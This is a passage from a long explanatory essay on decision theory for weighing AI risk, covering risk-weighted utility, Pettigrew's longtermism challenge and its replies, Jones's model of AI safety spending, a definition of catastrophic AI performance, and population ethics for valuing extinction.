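where the sum covers every outcome x, P(≥x) is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x, and P(>x) is the probability of a better one. If r(p) = p, the expression in square brackets is just the probability of x, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², bad outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and good outcomes get less. For Sheila, the even chance of 100 species is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25. An exponent of just over 1.03 is already enough to make 49 for certain the better choice.

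The same function fits Allais's choices. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million has 0.5 and 500 million has 1. With r(p) = p², A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.495, while C scores 0.006 and D scores 0.01. A therefore ranks above B, and D above C, without counting disappointment as part of any outcome. Buchak proved that preferences can be represented this way if they satisfy axioms much like Savage's, with a weaker condition in place of the sure-thing principle.

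### The four futures with risk weighting

We apply p² to going ahead by starting from the worst outcome. Going ahead has a 0.95 chance of an outcome at least as good as X and a 0.85 chance of F.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −0.25 | 0.05 | 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 |
| X | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95² − 0.85² = 0.18 |
| F | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85² = 0.7225 |

Going ahead scores 0.7225 − 0.25 × 0.0975, or about 0.70. S is certain, so its utility stays at 0.8, and the developer should forgo the system. Under ordinary expected utility, going ahead scored 0.8375 and was the better choice.

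However, the utilities in this table came from the evaluator's judgements about gambles, and we converted those judgements into utilities by assuming that a gamble is worth its average. An evaluator who weights risk with p² doesn't accept that assumption, so we need to redo the conversion. The judgement that S is exactly as good as an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of X now gives

u(S) = 0.8² × 1 = 0.64.

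The judgement that X is exactly as good as a 20% chance of F with L otherwise gives

0 = 0.2² × 1 + (1 − 0.2²) × u(L),

so u(L) is about −0.04. Going ahead scores 0.7225 − 0.04 × 0.0975, or about 0.72. That is more than 0.64, so the developer should go ahead.

The verdict changed back because the evaluator's caution was already part of the judgement about S. Someone who dislikes risk, yet would accept a 20% chance of extinction for an 80% chance of flourishing, must think that flourishing is a very large improvement on the world as it is. Keeping S at 0.8 and then applying p² counts the caution twice. If the evaluator got the 0.8 another way, such as by comparing the sizes of the improvements directly, the caution is counted only once, and risk weighting does favour forgoing.

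But a cautious evaluator of that kind would also have answered the original questions differently. If they value S at 0.8 and L at −0.25, they would consider S as good as a gamble with about an 89% chance of F and otherwise X, and X as good as a gamble with about a 45% chance of F and otherwise L. With those answers, the ordinary method gives S 0.89 and going ahead 0.81, so forgoing the system also has the higher ordinary expected utility. In this example, the judgements about gambles matter more than the choice between the two theories.

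An extra question can help reveal which theory fits the evaluator. Suppose they give the original two answers, and we ask what chance of F, with L otherwise, is as good as S. Expected utility theory implies 84% and p² implies about 81%, but hardly anyone could judge a gamble between flourishing and permanent tyranny to within three percentage points.

### Could caution favour extinction?

Buchak's theory permits many attitudes to risk, so it leaves open whose attitude should govern a choice that affects everyone. Pettigrew explores what follows for longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to make it a good one. Longtermists usually argue that pursuing these priorities has the highest expected value. Pettigrew keeps their account of what is good and changes only the rule for handling risk.

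His model has four futures of its own. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

| Future | Utility | Probability if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give money to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, give it to one that raises that probability by the same amount, or do nothing. The probabilities of the other futures grow or shrink in proportion. By ordinary expected utility, giving to the first charity is clearly best, with a gain of about a billion units.

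Now let r(p) = p^1.5, which is fairly moderate. Sheila would value an even chance of 100 species or none the same as about 35 for certain. The long happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, because raising a tiny probability to the power of 1.5 makes it far smaller. The long miserable future's weight rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million, so it now gets almost five times the weight of the happy one despite being a hundred times less likely. Making a long future less likely therefore counts as an improvement, and the charity that promotes extinction ranks first.

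This argument covers people who are risk-averse themselves. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that they all value the summit equally and fear injury equally, and that three of them are too risk-averse to want to continue. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He argues that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the most cautious. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a donor who is willing to take risks should choose cautiously on their behalf.

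The model assumes that value is the total of human pleasure minus pain, and that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. At an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction ranks first if art and science multiply the value of the happy future by more than 2.5. At 1.6, promoting extinction still ranks first even if they multiply it by 8. Changing the initial probability of extinction does not change the ranking. The result is less stable if the donations also improve whatever future people have. At 1.5, the charity that prevents extinction then soon ranks higher, although more risk-averse donors may still rank it lower.

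In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, answer that even someone desperate to avoid a miserable future has better options than hastening extinction. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift probability from a miserable future to a happy or middling one than to shift the same amount to extinction. They also argue that realistic ways of hastening extinction would make misery more likely. For example, a rush to build advanced AI might leave humanity disempowered but alive.

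They also doubt that the hikers example shows what Pettigrew thinks it does. The leader may simply have a duty not to expose people to serious danger without their consent. Future people's attitudes to risk can also depend on the choice we are trying to make. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a couple who can have a child in their turbulent twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child in their thirties, who is sure to have a satisfactory one. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later one bold, so whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk would favour having had the other. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk both respects those attitudes and works when different people would exist in different outcomes.

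These replies do not refute the arithmetic, but it works only if the best outcome is both enormously good and very unlikely. The running example has no such outcome. F has a probability of 85%, so even with p², going ahead scores 0.70 while certain extinction scores 0.

### Choosing in stages

Risk weighting creates a further difficulty when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose a research project has a 50% chance of failing, which would leave the world at S. If it succeeds, the developer can either shelve the system and keep S, or release it, which has a 90% chance of leading to F and a 10% chance of causing extinction. S still has a utility of 0.8, and the risk weighting function is p².

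Before the project starts, a plan to release the system if it works scores

0.95² × 0.8 + 0.45² × 0.2 = 0.7625,

because there is a 95% chance of at least S and a 45% chance of F. A plan to shelve it scores 0.8, so shelving is better. But if the project succeeds, releasing the system scores 0.9² = 0.81, and the developer will want to release it after all.

A developer who foresees this change of mind would give up 0.02 in utility to have the project banned, since a guaranteed 0.78 is better than 0.7625. Yet they could have had S without that loss by running the project and shelving the result. Money-pump arguments rely on this kind of loss. Someone who maximises ordinary expected utility avoids it, because they favour release both before and after the project.

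More options can also make things worse for a risk-weighted chooser. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet will share the same fate, with a 70% chance that both become utopias and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. If each utopia has a utility of 100 and each dystopia −100, weighting by p² gives the gamble on one planet a score of −2, slightly worse than extinction at 0. On this reasoning, humanity will end itself sooner or later. It can do so now, or first wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it stop civilisation from emerging on the other planet. Ending now leaves the other planet's gamble, which scores −2, while waiting scores −15.5. The chance to prevent a gamble that the theory rejects makes the prospect worse, because the new middle outcome takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia.

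Buchak has defended her theory against other objections from Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Briggs also objected that risk-weighted choosers lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak thinks these arguments fail but do show some drawbacks of her theory.

A defender could say that the developer should make the best plan at the start and stick to it, which here means shelving the system even after the project succeeds. The developer would then lose nothing. But a second developer, who first considers the question after the same project has succeeded, has no plan to stick to and should release the system. The two developers agree about every probability and utility, have the same attitude to risk and face the same choice, yet on this view they should act differently because one started thinking about it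 earlier.

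## Setting a common scale for wealth, death and disaster

In the running example, the utility of 0.8 for S comes from an invented judgement about gambles. An evaluator making a real decision needs figures with some evidence behind them. Three common ways to get them are to ask people which gambles they would accept, to work out a value from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and to assume a formula for how much wealth adds to a life.

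### Asking people about gambles

Health economists use standard gambles to score illnesses. If a patient would accept at most a 10% chance of immediate death for a treatment that otherwise restores full health, life with the illness gets a utility of 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. But nobody knows what F or L would be like, whereas the patient knows the illness.

The closest evidence on extinction comes from surveys about a similar threshold, though respondents did not choose between gambles. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 people in China.

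These thresholds are easy to shift. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, one group first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for people who weren't asked about the city. Yet both groups gave extinction about the same priority relative to issues such as healthcare and education. If answers to a standard gamble shifted this much, the utility of S would rise from 0.8 to 0.905. Going ahead scores 0.8375, so asking about the city first would reverse the verdict.

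Teaching people the theory didn't lower their thresholds either. After 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, participants in another experiment had a median threshold of 20%, compared with 22% for an untrained group. The trained group, however, gave a lower estimate of the chance of extinction, 5% instead of 12%.

### The price of a small risk

People's actual choices may be better evidence than their answers about imaginary treatments. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that raises their chance of dying that year by 1 in 10,000. On average, one more of them will die each year, and together they receive an extra $10 million. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, although no worker has agreed to die for that sum, only to take a small risk for a small one.

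The economist Danial Lashkari shows how this connects to utility in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Set the utility of death at 0. Someone with wealth w and a probability π of dying has an expected utility of (1 − π) × u(w). If π rises slightly, w has to rise too for the person to be no worse off. For small risks, the extra wealth needed per unit of extra risk is

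value of a statistical life = u(w) / u′(w),

where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. The figure therefore compares being alive with having a little more money, which puts death and wealth on one scale. It provides no utility for lock-in, because nobody takes a job that carries a known risk of permanent tyranny.

### A formula for consumption

To score a future in which people are far richer, an evaluator also has to know how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists usually assume a formula with constant relative risk aversion, in which people feel the same about gambling a given percentage of their consumption whether they are rich or poor:

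u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

Here c is consumption and γ is the curvature. An extra dollar adds utility in proportion to c^(−γ), so if γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption makes the next dollar worth a quarter as much to them. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c.

The constant ū doesn't affect choices between gambles over consumption alone, since it adds the same amount to every outcome. It matters when death is a possible outcome and its utility is fixed at 0. If γ is 2 and there is no constant, u(c) is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so death would have a higher utility than any life. Evaluators therefore choose ū to match the value of a statistical life.

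The figures for this example come from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. Spread evenly over 40 remaining years, this value is 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life. If today's consumption is set to 1, then u(1) must be 4.5, and with γ = 2 the formula is u(c) = 5.5 − 1/c.

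The table gives the highest immediate risk of death worth taking for a lifelong increase in consumption. All three rows match the same $10 million.

| Curvature (γ) | Twice the consumption | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 49% | 80% |
| 1 | 13% | 34% | 51% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% | 18% |

The rows give similar values for a doubling and very different values for a hundredfold increase. Data on small risks fix the starting point and slope of the curve at today's consumption, but they provide little information about how it bends far from that level, which an evaluator of AI needs to know.

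Jones sets γ at 2. Lashkari cites studies in which the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income, and calculates that this implies a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. On that evidence, people should accept much larger risks for great wealth than Jones's curve implies.

Suppose F were simply a life with more consumption, and L kept its utility of −0.25. If F doubled consumption, S would score at least 0.84 on all three curves, and the developer should forgo the system. If F multiplied consumption by ten, the developer should go ahead on all three, though the margin would be only 0.004 when γ is 2.

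The formula is much worse at scoring L. With γ at 2, it rates a life as worse than death only if consumption falls below about 18% of today's American average, or roughly $10,000 a year. A regime that terrorized its subjects but kept them well fed would score well above extinction. The formula also implies that a large part of the world's population would be better off dead today, which is absurd. It was fitted to Americans at American incomes and shouldn't be trusted at incomes so much lower.

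### How much to spend against AI risk

Jones uses these tools to ask what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In his 2024 paper, he asked what risk would be worth taking for AI's benefits. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but the payment protects the rest of a person's life. Spread over twenty years, it is more than 5% of GDP a year.

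Being willing to pay for safety doesn't mean that money can buy it. Jones therefore multiplies the risk and the value of life by the effectiveness of spending. If s is the share of income spent, the best level satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones uses the values 0.01, 1% and 180, which give 1.8%. The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Jones considers this a plausible minimum, but doesn't derive it from data on AI safety work.

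In the full model, extinction can happen once, after ten years. The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can lower it to 0.5% at most. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

This is almost nine times the rough estimate, mainly because spending is more effective in the model. At the best level of spending, a 1% increase lowers the risk by 0.275% of its level instead of 0.01%. The value of remaining life is lower than before, at about 102 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older, the model discounts the future, and people who have given up consumption value each dollar more. Multiplying 0.275 × 0.67% × 102 gives about 18.8%, which corresponds to a spending share of 15.8%.

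| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it, and averaged about 12% in the rest. In the baseline case, the best share falls to zero if spending is five times less effective. The case for spending on safety is strong if the money reduces risk about as well as Jones assumes, which nobody has measured.

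These model results are from the March 2025 version. The abstract of the chapter Jones later published in *The Economics of Transformative AI* keeps the $10 million, $100,000 and 5% figures and the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. Based on the rough estimate, Jones called spending at least 1.8% "likely optimal" in January 2025, but by March wrote only that it "could be optimal".

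In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

### From small risks to large ones

Multiplying $10 million by the risk of death assumes that people would pay the same amount per unit of risk as the risk grows. They can't, because their money is limited. At that rate, removing a 23% risk would be worth $2.3 million, more than the $2.24 million the average American will consume in 40 years.

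The formula shows where the straight line fails. Suppose someone gives up a fraction f of their consumption for life to remove an immediate risk p of death. With γ at 2, the most they should give up satisfies

5.5 − 1/(1 − f) = (1 − p) × 4.5,

so f = 4.5p / (1 + 4.5p).

| Risk removed | Straight line | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% of consumption | 4.3% |
| 10% | 45% | 31% |
| 20% | 90% | 47% |
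| 50% | 225% | 69% |

The error is small at the 1% risk in Jones's baseline, but large at the 10% or higher risk that some researchers assign to AI.

The straight line errs in the opposite direction when people are paid to accept a risk. It implies that a 45% rise in consumption would make up for a 10% risk of death, while the formula requires a doubling. For a 20% risk, no amount of money is enough, because utility can never exceed 5.5, and 80% of 5.5 is 4.4, which is below the current 4.5. So the $10 million figure can overstate what people would pay to escape a large risk and understate what they would need in return for accepting one, such as the risk a developer asks them to take by going ahead.

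### Everyone at once

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones's method has to treat extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. A worker who takes a dangerous job, however, expects the rest of the world to carry on. Chevalier doubts that societies value extinction as a sum of individual deaths, and uses asteroid defence as a test.

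By Chevalier's generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on planetary defence and has perhaps halved the risk. Over ten years, this lowers the chance that an asteroid wipes out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that avoids about 4,000 expected deaths, at a cost of roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure, for people who are ten years older, is $7.5 million.

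The calculation counts an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill every American. Leaving those asteroids out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still far below Jones's. But low spending is weak evidence that extinction matters less than the deaths it involves. Chevalier also suggests that the public may not understand tiny probabilities and that countries may prefer to let others pay, and neither explanation depends on how bad extinction would be.

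People say they want more spent on preventing extinction than their governments spend. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American wanted 11% of global income spent on reducing extinction risks from all causes. But another sample ranked extinction sixth of eight issues on average, below law and order.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare losses of life rather than money, using a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. If extinction is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, the first difference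 is four times the second.

Most people agreed that the first difference was greater. The table shows the percentage who chose the second, in samples of 1,251 British and 855 American participants. Each participant saw one version of the question.

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
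| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Among Oxford students, 37% chose the second difference in the basic version and 77% in the version with the wonderful future. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% chose it even in the basic version.

The wonderful future describes different outcomes, so an evaluator should expect different answers. The reminder's effect is more troubling. The reminder mostly points out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction, which was already true in the basic version, yet it doubled the percentage in both countries. An evaluator who took utilities from the basic version would partly be measuring what people had failed to consider. The American and Oxford samples were replications of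 the British one. Coleman and colleagues' later surveys did not repeat the comparison.

### Choosing the reference points

Schubert and colleagues measured each loss from a fixed starting point. Researchers who study AI systems mathematically have often used the best and worst results that any system could achieve as their reference points. On that scale, how bad extinction appears depends on the values of the best and worst outcomes. With F at 1 and L at −0.25, X is 80% of the way from best to worst. If the evaluator lowers L to −9, X is only 10% of the way down, although nothing about extinction has changed.

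*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference points. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the AI agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect from a world that develops with no relation to human preferences. Formally, it is the value of a sequence of states drawn from the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

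They illustrate this with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. A random arrangement of blocks will almost certainly contain no city, so everything the players built is gone. It will also almost certainly not contain the city the designer would hate most, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case. This fits the common worry that an AI system pursuing some other goal will destroy what people value as a side effect, without malice.

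An agent's performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In a worked example on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the progress they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected score of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic, because people would lose half of what they had and could expect. Rescaling the utilities doesn't affect the result. The same is true of Greaves's test for existential catastrophe, but that test uses immediate extinction as the lower reference point instead of the orthogonal value.

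In the running example, the baseline is S, at 0.8. If a world with no relation to human preferences would have no people in it, the orthogonal value is 0, the same as extinction (X). Extinction then loses 100% of the distance between the baseline and the orthogonal value, however bad lock-in (L) is. Lock-in, at −0.25, loses about 131%, but η stops at 1, so the definition can't distinguish it from extinction.

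The definition also applies to expected performance, not individual outcomes. Going ahead has an expected utility of 0.8375, which is above the baseline, so it isn't catastrophic to any degree, despite its 15% chance of extinction or lock-in. An evaluator who wants to flag that risk has to report it separately.

If a rival would build a more dangerous system anyway, the baseline is the expected utility of the future without the developer's system, not S. Suppose that baseline is 0.6. A system with an expected utility of 0.7 would then be an improvement, even though it falls below S by an eighth of the difference in utility between the present world and extinction.

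## Counting the people an extinction would prevent

Jones's method adds up the deaths of people alive today. It doesn't justify adding as the way to combine what happens to different people, or establish whether the sum should include everyone an extinction would prevent from being born. A theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports adding, but only when the same people exist in every possible outcome.

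### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi stated the theorem in terms of preferences. Broome restates it in terms of betterness, with three premises:

1. For each person, the ordering of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ordering of prospects by how good they are overall, or "general betterness", satisfies the same axioms.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, it is better overall. Broome calls this the principle of personal good.

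It follows that we can choose the scales of people's utilities so that general utility is their sum:

v = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

None of the premises involves addition, but a case with two people, Ann and Bob, shows how it follows from them. Each has a utility of 0 in their worst outcome and 1 in their best. Let v(1, 0) be the general utility of an outcome that is best for Ann and worst for Bob, and let v(0, 0) be 0. The argument compares two coin tosses.

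| Toss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Opposite fates | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

Both tosses give Ann an expected utility of ½, and both give Bob ½. They are equally good for each person, so by the principle of personal good they are equally good overall. General utility is also expectational, which means that

½v(1, 1) + ½v(0, 0) = ½v(1, 0) + ½v(0, 1).

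Since v(0, 0) is 0, v(1, 1) equals v(1, 0) + v(0, 1), so Ann's and Bob's contributions simply add up.

The same reasoning works for any utilities a and b, because a coin toss between (a, b) and (0, 0) is as good for each person as one between (a, 0) and (0, b). If v(1, 0) is larger than v(0, 1), Ann's utility has more weight than Bob's, but we can remove the difference by changing the unit of her scale, so the theorem doesn't establish that Ann and Bob count equally.

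The argument also assumes that heads has the same probability in all three orderings. Broome explains that the premises can all be true only if it does. This is a severe restriction on people's preferences, and the farmers in the flooded valley would not meet it, because they disagreed about which bank would burst. Someone evaluating betterness can avoid the problem by using the same probabilities for everyone.

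### From utilities to wellbeing

The theorem adds up people's utilities, and a person's utility may be a curved function of their wellbeing. Suppose it is the square root. If Ann and Bob each have a wellbeing of 1, their utilities sum to 2. If Ann has 0 and Bob has 2, the sum is about 1.41, although total wellbeing is the same. Ranking distributions this way is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If utility equals wellbeing, the two distributions tie, as utilitarianism implies. Deriving utilitarianism from Harsanyi's theorem therefore requires Bernoulli's hypothesis, that risk to wellbeing is neither good nor bad in itself.

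Broome points out that, under the theorem, the curve that makes inequality in wellbeing bad also makes risk to wellbeing bad, to the same degree. This is surprising, because fairness seems to matter when one person gains at another's expense, but not when someone risks only their own wellbeing.

This connection strengthens Broome's case for Bernoulli's hypothesis, because the utilities that weigh Ann's possible gain against her own possible loss also weigh her gain against Bob's loss. Prioritarians reject the hypothesis, so they need another measure of wellbeing, such as one based on trading off years of life.

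The economist Peter Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the theorem's second premise. For example, a drug might be able to save either Ann or Bob, who have equal claims to it. If saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Bob, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the drug to Ann. Yet the toss seems better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

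Some prioritarians accept the objection. According to Broome, David McCarthy gives up the second premise and defends prioritarianism about people's prospects. For example, if we take the square root of each person's expected utility before adding, the coin toss scores 1.41 and giving Ann the drug without a toss scores 1. Wlodek Rabinowicz instead gives up the principle of personal good. An evaluator who wants to keep all three premises can describe the outcomes more fully, so that Bob dying after a fair toss and Bob dying without a chance count as different outcomes. Fairness of this kind matters less for extinction, since everyone would share the same fate.

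### Billions of deaths and trillions of missing lives

Ann and Bob exist however the coin lands. As Greaves notes, Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, but extinction changes who will ever live.

*A Small Chance of Disaster* (Broome, 2013) uses climate change to show how much this could matter. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that a small chance of catastrophe was the main thing to worry about. Broome first compares deaths. The climate change that is likely to happen will kill tens of millions of people. A catastrophe could kill billions, but at a probability of 1% the expected number of deaths is also in the tens of millions, so deaths in a catastrophe don't dominate the calculation.

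Broome estimates, very conservatively, that extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of people from existing. A 1% chance of preventing even ten trillion lives is an expected loss of 100 billion lives, at least a thousand times the expected number of deaths. Broome doesn't conclude that this settles the matter. He thinks the badness of a catastrophe must be finite, and that we first have to decide whether it is bad at all for people not to exist.

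In the running example, a 10% chance of extinction meant 800 million expected deaths. If survival would lead to ten trillion future people, going ahead also prevents a trillion lives in expectation. Whether the utility of X should include those lives matters far more than any plausible correction to the number of deaths.

### The intuition of neutrality

Many people think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, unless that person's life would be terrible. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. It would simplify the evaluation of X, since it would seem to let us ignore the trillions of missing lives and count only the harm to people alive now.

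In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome finds the intuition attractive but argues that it is false. He first rejects the explanation that extra people use up resources, because people who already exist use resources too, and we try hard to keep them alive.

The main argument is about what "neutral" could mean. The table gives lifetime wellbeing in four outcomes adapted from examples in Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023).

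| Outcome | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Never exists |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

If adding Bob is neutral because it leaves the world equally good, then outcomes 2 and 3 are both as good as outcome 1, and so as good as each other. But outcome 3 is better than outcome 2, because it is better for Bob and no worse for Ann.

A defender can say instead that outcomes 1 and 2 are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. This avoids the contradiction, but it implies that outcome 4 isn't worse than outcome 1. Outcome 4 is better than outcome 2, because it has a higher total and shares it equally, and outcome 2 isn't worse than outcome 1. Yet moving from outcome 1 to outcome 4 harms Ann, and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Bob. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it stops the harm to Ann from making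 the outcome worse.

If trillions of future lives are neutral in this greedy sense, their absence could cancel the badness of eight billion early deaths, and extinction would not be worse than survival. Broome considers the corresponding conclusion about climate change absurd. He infers that at most one level of wellbeing can be neutral in a given situation. Adding someone makes the world better if their wellbeing is above that level and worse if it is below.

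Mogensen reports that several philosophers would rather give up the assumption that a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad overall. This position is consistent, but it doesn't justify the simple evaluation of X. On this view, neutral lives can cancel good things as well as bad ones, so even someone who valued the survival of art and science for their own sake might be unable to conclude that survival is better.

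Broome thinks part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about duty. A couple may do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. This could matter to a developer asking what it owes future people, but it doesn't help an evaluator rank S and X.

Another way to keep future people from dominating the sum is to discount later wellbeing. Broome rejects this too, because at a discount rate high enough to make future populations unimportant, the killing of thousands in Julius Caesar's Gallic Wars would be far worse than the killing of millions in the two World Wars.

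### Scoring extinction on four views

If population matters, an evaluator needs a theory of how. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, sets out the main candidates:

- **The total view** adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.
- **The average view** divides that total by the number of people who ever live.
- **Critical-level views** subtract a fixed amount α from each person's wellbeing before adding. A new person makes the world better only if their wellbeing is above α.
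- **Person-affecting views** come in many versions. One counts only people who will exist whichever option we choose.

We can compare these views using invented numbers, with wellbeing measured in good years of life. In the past, 100 billion people had 20 good years each. The 8 billion people alive now will have 60 each if humanity survives, but only 20 if it goes extinct today. Survival would also lead to 10 trillion future people with 60 each.

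On the total view, the loss from extinction is 8 billion × 40 + 10 trillion × 60, or about 600 trillion good years. We can't compare this directly with a fall in the average, so we convert each score in the table into early deaths. One early death is the loss of 40 good years by someone alive today, in a world where humanity survives.

| View | How bad extinction is, in early deaths |
|---|---|
| Total | 15 trillion |
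| Average | 10 trillion |
| Critical-level, α = 40 | 5 trillion |
| Critical-level, α = 70 | −2.5 trillion (extinction is better) |
| Person-affecting | 8 billion |

Extinction is almost 1,900 times as bad on the total view as on the person-affecting view. Raising the critical level from 40 to 70 changes extinction from a catastrophe into an improvement, because every future life then counts as a loss.

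The average view depends on people whom the choice can't affect. Extinction lowers the average from 59.6 good years per person to 20. If future people had only 15 good years each, survival would lower the average below 20, and extinction would be better on this view. On the total view, extinction would still be as bad as 3.8 trillion early deaths.

The average view also changes if the world contains a vast number of other beings whose wellbeing counts. Adding N people with wellbeing w to a background population of B, whose average is b, changes the overall average by

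N × (w − b) / (B + N).

When B is enormous, this is close to N × (w − b) divided by a constant, which ranks the options as a critical-level view with α = b would. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that many non-additive views behave like additive ones in this way. So an evaluator who adopts the average view can't assume that the number of future people doesn't matter.

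Each theory also has implications that are hard to accept. The total view implies that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, for example, a trillion people with 1 good year each would be better than ten billion with 60 each.

On the average view, adding a person who suffers can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. If ten people have a welfare of 60 each, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 53.6, while adding ten people at 20 lowers it to 40. Critical-level views have the same problem. If the critical level α is 40, adding three people at 20 each is worse than adding one person at −10.

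Person-affecting views leave out too much. F and L would soon contain entirely different people, so the person-affecting view in the table would give no weight to whether those people flourished or lived under tyranny.

Greaves explains that a new theory couldn't remove all of these difficulties, because several impossibility theorems prove that no theory can satisfy every condition on certain lists of plausible conditions. An evaluator has to give up at least one condition from each list, and some philosophers choose to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

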